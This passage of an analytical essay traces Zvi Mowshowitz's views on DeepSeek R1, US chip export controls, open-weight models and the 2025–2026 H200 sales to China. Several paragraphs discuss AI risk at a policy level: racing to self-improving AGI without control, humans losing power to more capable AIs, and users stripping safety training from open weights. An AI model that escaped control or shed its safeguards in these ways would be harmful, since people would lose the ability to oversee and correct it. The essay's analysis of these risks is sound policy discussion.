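Huawei had also depended on TSMC for some of its output. Reports in October 2024 revealed that TSMC had made Huawei at least hundreds of thousands of chip components that the controls prohibited. In April 2025 Thompson himself described Huawei's new supercomputer as built "with outside help".

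These figures make the equipment controls look more successful than Thompson thought when he called them mostly a failure because of their loopholes. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, called the equipment controls a stunning success and argued that there would be no debate about selling chips to China if it could make enough good ones itself.

### Would sales have slowed Huawei down?

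Thompson's plan assumed that Chinese companies would buy fewer Huawei chips if they could get better ones. But if Huawei could still sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei.

The evidence from 2025 favours Mowshowitz on this. In *AI #111* that spring, he quoted a specialist who said China couldn't make enough chips for its own needs and was "critically reliant" on Nvidia's. McGuire also expected Chinese demand to exceed domestic supply. Later in the year China was turning down H20s, which The Cognitive Revolution discussed in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. A government willing to do that can protect demand for domestic chips whatever the US sells. China's refusal of H20s doesn't fully test Thompson's proposal, because he wanted to offer China much better chips.

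Thompson may still have been right that American restrictions gave China a strong push towards making its own chips, but lifting them would not necessarily make China stop. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a meeting in February 2025 at which Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that his earlier worries about China's lack of advanced chips had eased. CSIS, a Washington think tank that supported the controls, thought they could slow China's efforts but not stop them.

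### Chinese AI since R1

On the day of the selloff, Mowshowitz expected DeepSeek to release V4 and R2 in 2025 and thought they would be far better than V3 and R1. DeepSeek didn't release V4 until 2026. In April of that year, a commenter on ChinaTalk was still sharing its supposedly leaked specifications. A chip shortage could explain the wait, but AI companies release models late for many reasons, and DeepSeek hadn't promised the 2025 release that Mowshowitz guessed.

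Chinese companies' own statements about computing power are stronger evidence. Smith reported in April 2026 that some leading Chinese companies had publicly blamed a shortage of computing power for holding back their models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was arguing at the time that China already had plenty. But he also said that Chinese researchers were "limited in compute" and came up with very clever algorithms as a result. Thompson had said something similar about DeepSeek.

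Measurements of the performance gap between American and Chinese models differ widely. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), citing Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. China Daily is state-owned, but its figure continues the trend.

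Then the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding realistic software engineering, scientific research and more questions that it keeps private. Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports the results in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models had pulled ahead again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version.

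A small percentage gap can mean that a test is too easy. Two models that score 95 and 92 are about 3 percent apart, but the test may have few questions left to separate them. Qi, who works in the Chinese AI industry, thought the new index was fairer because it was closer to the difficult work people now want from AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, whereas R1 had appeared only a few months after o1.

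The US lead therefore seems to have survived R1 and may have grown, as supporters of the controls predicted. It is much harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Ahmed also blames China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, while Qi thinks American companies may be pulling away because they use AI to improve their own AI. The US also loosened its chip rules in 2025 and 2026, so events in those years don't isolate the effect of the 2023 ban.

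## What did he fear the panic would lead to, and what did governments do?

Mowshowitz worried more about how Washington would react to R1 than about R1 itself. He warned at the end of *Lemon, It's Wednesday* that the US was close to making "two equal and opposite deadly mistakes".

Mowshowitz feared the panic would lead to two mistakes. One was a rush to build AGI before China, and then AI far beyond human ability, with no plan for keeping people alive and in control afterwards. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", the false belief in late-1950s America that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in nuclear missiles. The other was giving up, with the US dropping the export controls and letting its companies publish the weights of their strongest models, including any future AGI.

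President Trump said DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call" and promised to "dominate everything". David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies. The Washington Post reported that prominent people in the technology industry saw DeepSeek's rise as an argument for sharing AI openly. Mowshowitz thought it was closer to an argument against doing so. In his view, DeepSeek had learned from ideas that American companies hadn't guarded well enough, then given away its own. He wanted American companies to use DeepSeek's ideas while guarding their own better.

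His own proposals were modest. In *On DeepSeek's r1* he asked for some transparency about the largest training runs, which companies apparently no longer had to report after the repeal. He also wanted better security and some groundwork for cooperation with China. A week later he added a proposal on immigration, suggesting that America could try hiring DeepSeek's engineers if it didn't want China to have DeepSeek.

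### Why he backed the controls and opposed the race

He separated the two in his argument with Dario Amodei. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help to build better AI.

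Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. He wasn't very worried about smuggling, because a country can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He also wanted to ban the H20 chip.

In his fourth post, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei in supporting the chip export controls. He said it would be a major mistake not to enforce them and described the H20 as Nvidia's latest attempt to violate their spirit. But he found Amodei's talk of a lasting American lead "alarming and deeply disappointing", especially from the head of a company founded to make AI safe. He read it as a call to rush to AGI and then let AI improve itself, in order to beat China. He also doubted that the future would divide neatly between two countries. Several American companies might compete with each other as well as with China, and he wasn't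 sure that governments would end up controlling the companies rather than the reverse.

Mowshowitz's reading of Amodei's essay seems fair. Amodei hoped that AI would help build better AI quickly enough to put the US permanently ahead, and he didn't say in the essay how anyone would keep that process under control. But he never used the word "race" there, and he presented a lasting lead only as a possibility. He said the aim was to stop China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

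Someone can want China to have fewer chips without wanting a race. A country that is well ahead can slow down and check its work, which a country level with its rival would be afraid to do. But a lead only improves safety if someone decides to use it that way, and Amodei wanted to use it to get further ahead. Mowshowitz had no obvious way to support the controls without also helping the people who wanted them for the race.

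The controls may also add to the hostility that drives the race. Readers argued about this under *Please do not sell B30A chips to China*, a LessWrong post about a stronger Nvidia chip. One thought the US was already as reckless as it could be and that its confrontation with China was the real danger. Another replied that things can always get worse and that chip sales are hard to undo. That is a good reason to be careful about selling, but it doesn't make talks with China any easier.

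Mowshowitz wanted talks with China and thought R1 strengthened the case for cooperation, though he admitted that this was "not all that tractable". He was encouraged that DeepSeek had signed AI safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed Chinese institute. They weren't legally binding, and he thought that even keeping them fully would be nowhere near enough, but they suggested that some agreement was possible. He didn't explain how Washington could restrict China's chips more tightly and also persuade it to cooperate. One answer would be to offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions, which requires having controls to relax.

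He also acknowledged that R1 had barely changed his recommendations, and told readers that this "should make you suspicious". He wrote that people who respond to any surprise by saying their plan matters "now more than ever" deserve scepticism, particularly when the plan has just become less likely to work. He defended his recommendations by arguing that R1 had changed the timing but not where AI was heading, and that he knew of no better measures the government might adopt.

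Amodei then made this kind of argument, writing that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Mowshowitz summarized this as "now more than ever" and endorsed it without applying his own test. Amodei doesn't do very well on that test, because he thought DeepSeek's costs were on a trend he had expected all along. The releases should therefore have changed his view of the controls only a little, mainly by showing how good Chinese engineers were.

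### Open weights

Mowshowitz argued against publishing the weights of the strongest models because a company can't take them back, and anyone who has them can remove the safety training, a step he called trivial. R1 added to the problem because reasoning training was so cheap that a company publishing only a base model has, in effect, also published a reasoning model that will do whatever its user asks.

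He didn't think R1 itself was likely to cause a disaster. He thought the only known protection was that open models weren't yet capable enough to do the worst things, but DeepSeek's stated mission was to build AGI and release it. If it succeeded, he expected someone to use the AGI to help make a biological weapon, or to tell it to improve itself. The usual reply is that people with good intentions will have better AI, or more of it. He thought this would be enough protection only if defence wasn't much harder than attack and the defenders stayed ahead indefinitely.

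Amodei's essay suggests a limit to the argument about base models. He thought reasoning training was cheap only because it was new, and that companies would soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it, then billions, after which few could match the best results. If he is right, releasing a base model lets anyone make a decent reasoning model, but not necessarily a leading one. This weakens the claim about cheap reasoning, but not the one about removing safety training.

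Thompson took nearly the opposite view of openness. His January piece for Stratechery recalled that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because people might misuse it. Six years later, anyone could download a dramatically better model. He thought OpenAI's decision had been arrogant and futile, and that AI companies' calls for regulation mostly protected them from competitors. He understood the fear of AI catastrophe, but he didn't think anyone could stop the technology. He therefore favored openness, because he preferred a world with many AIs to one ruled by "an unaccountable board".

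Mowshowitz was astounded that intelligent people could believe this. If AI is going to be more capable than people, he didn't see how making as many AIs as possible, beyond anyone's collective control, would help. He argued that spreading power around is good for people as long as they are the most capable things on the planet, but that it empowers the AIs once they are more capable. He feared that people would end up with no power even if nobody intended harm, because people and companies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. Thompson was instead afraid of the wrong people having too much power.

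The GPT-2 example shows that one company can't keep a technology from the world by holding back its own weights. It provides little evidence about whether releasing a dangerous model would be safe, because GPT-2 wasn't dangerous. But Mowshowitz had only a partial answer to Thompson's practical point. He thought most companies would stop using a model if governments ever banned hosting it, though he accepted that a ban wouldn't stop determined people. He didn't want such a ban in 2025.

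By 2026 the argument had turned to American dependence on Chinese models. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quotes Thompson as saying in July that restrictions on American AI had left US companies "dependent on China for their defenses" in cybersecurity. He wanted looser limits on cybersecurity work with Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol models, and equal terms for American companies that publish weights. More American open models would reduce the dependence on China but wouldn't ease Mowshowitz's worry, because users can strip the safety training from an American model just as easily.

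### What happened to the controls

On 29 January Mowshowitz begged officials not to be "so suicidal as to remove or weaken" the chip export controls. Later that week he heard that the administration was considering limits on the H20, and he thought this strongly suggested that Biden's diffusion rules would survive. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding them.

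Noah Smith was more accurate about the general direction. He wrote in early 2025 that the controls were working but that China would try to use the excitement over DeepSeek to give Trump "political cover" to cancel them.

The US government first tightened the rules on chip sales to China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s there. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing on 15 April and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The restriction lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

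He went much further on 8 December 2025, when he approved sales of the H200. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue this time. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced the same day that an operation had intercepted $160 million worth of chips from smugglers, who had been sending H200s and other chips to China.

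The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, called the approval a "sharp break in U.S. strategy", but thought its importance would depend on what the administration did next. The administration continued, and CSIS's *Export Controls* describes the Commerce Department approving licences for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case. In April, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) wrote in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the government appeared committed to its course. They thought the rules should protect America's lead in total computing power, instead of just keeping China a chip generation behind.

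### Mowshowitz on the H200

In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, Mowshowitz accused the US of preparing to sell much of its main advantage in AI for "30 pieces of silver". The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and China didn't expect to make anything better until the end of 2027. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Chinese companies using H200s would pay about 50 percent more to train models than American companies using Blackwell chips, and two to six times as much to run them. If the sales had to go ahead, he wanted strict limits on quantity and no sales of later chips.

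In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF argued that the sales would take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. It objected to the 25 percent fee, which it said would undermine these benefits. Mowshowitz disliked the sales, so he mildly favoured the fee because he expected it to reduce them.

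He didn't believe that the chips would make China dependent, because companies can move models between different kinds of chip without losing much efficiency. Anthropic was already using three kinds. He also still thought that sales wouldn't slow China's own chipmaking.

When asked whether there was a good case for the sales beyond a general belief in trade, Mowshowitz wrote "Essentially no." One of his readers replied that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and that the American embargo on Japan had helped bring about Pearl Harbor. This is close to Thompson's argument about Taiwan, which Mowshowitz had dismissed in a sentence ten months earlier. He may have been right to reject it, but he should have explained why.

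He also argued mostly in terms of American advantage, writing of "strategic supremacy" and of selling ammunition to a rival. That was probably sensible if he hoped to persuade Washington, but it was less likely to persuade people like alesziegler, who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether easing the controls was good or bad for humanity and found the arguments against easing them unconvincing.

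Trump justified the decision by citing American jobs and the billions that Nvidia had spent on weakened chips "that nobody wanted", not DeepSeek. Mowshowitz blamed lobbying, particularly by Sacks, and Trump's failure to understand how good the H200 was. The US weakened the controls, as Mowshowitz had feared, but ordinary commercial pressure seems to explain this better than panic over R1. The administration still talked about an AI race, but Mowshowitz thought anyone who wanted to sell China the H200 couldn't really be making it a priority to win.

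### The argument with Jensen Huang

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nvidia's chief executive in *Jensen Huang*, spending almost 40 minutes on whether to sell AI chips to China. Huang said China already had plenty of computing power, but also that America would suffer badly if Nvidia lost the Chinese market. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

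Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thought Huang was contradicting himself and cared only about selling chips. He argued that if the models and applications are Chinese, it hardly matters to America whose chips they run on. He again disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares. As a compromise, he suggested that Nvidia could discuss selling chips to China once it had met Western demand, but said Huang opposed that too. To avoid being misunderstood, he added, "This is not me saying we should race".

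Patel had asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Huang suggested that the US and China talk and agree not to use AI for hacking. Mowshowitz supported talks but called this answer naive. He wrote that China had ignored earlier promises about cyberattacks and that nobody could check whether it kept a new one. Chinese companies also publish their models, so even a sincere promise from Beijing wouldn't stop North Korea from using them for hacking. He thought countries would find it easier to agree not to create a dangerous ability than not to use it.

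This explains the connection between his views better than anything he wrote in January 2025. Chip controls could delay dangerous models while governments worked out a verifiable agreement, and open weights would make any such agreement much harder to enforce. The strategy of delay still depends on governments using the time to negotiate.

China's decision about whether to buy may have mattered more than Huang's dispute with the critics. Reality Is Malleable's *The Chip Door China May Not Walk Through*, an anonymous essay citing Reuters, says no H200s had reached China even after Washington approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. Beijing apparently wanted companies to keep investing in domestic chips. In December Mowshowitz had written that only two things could stop the US decision to allow the sales from being terrible. One was a Chinese refusal to buy, and the other was a secret remote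 control in the chips, which he had no reason to think existed.
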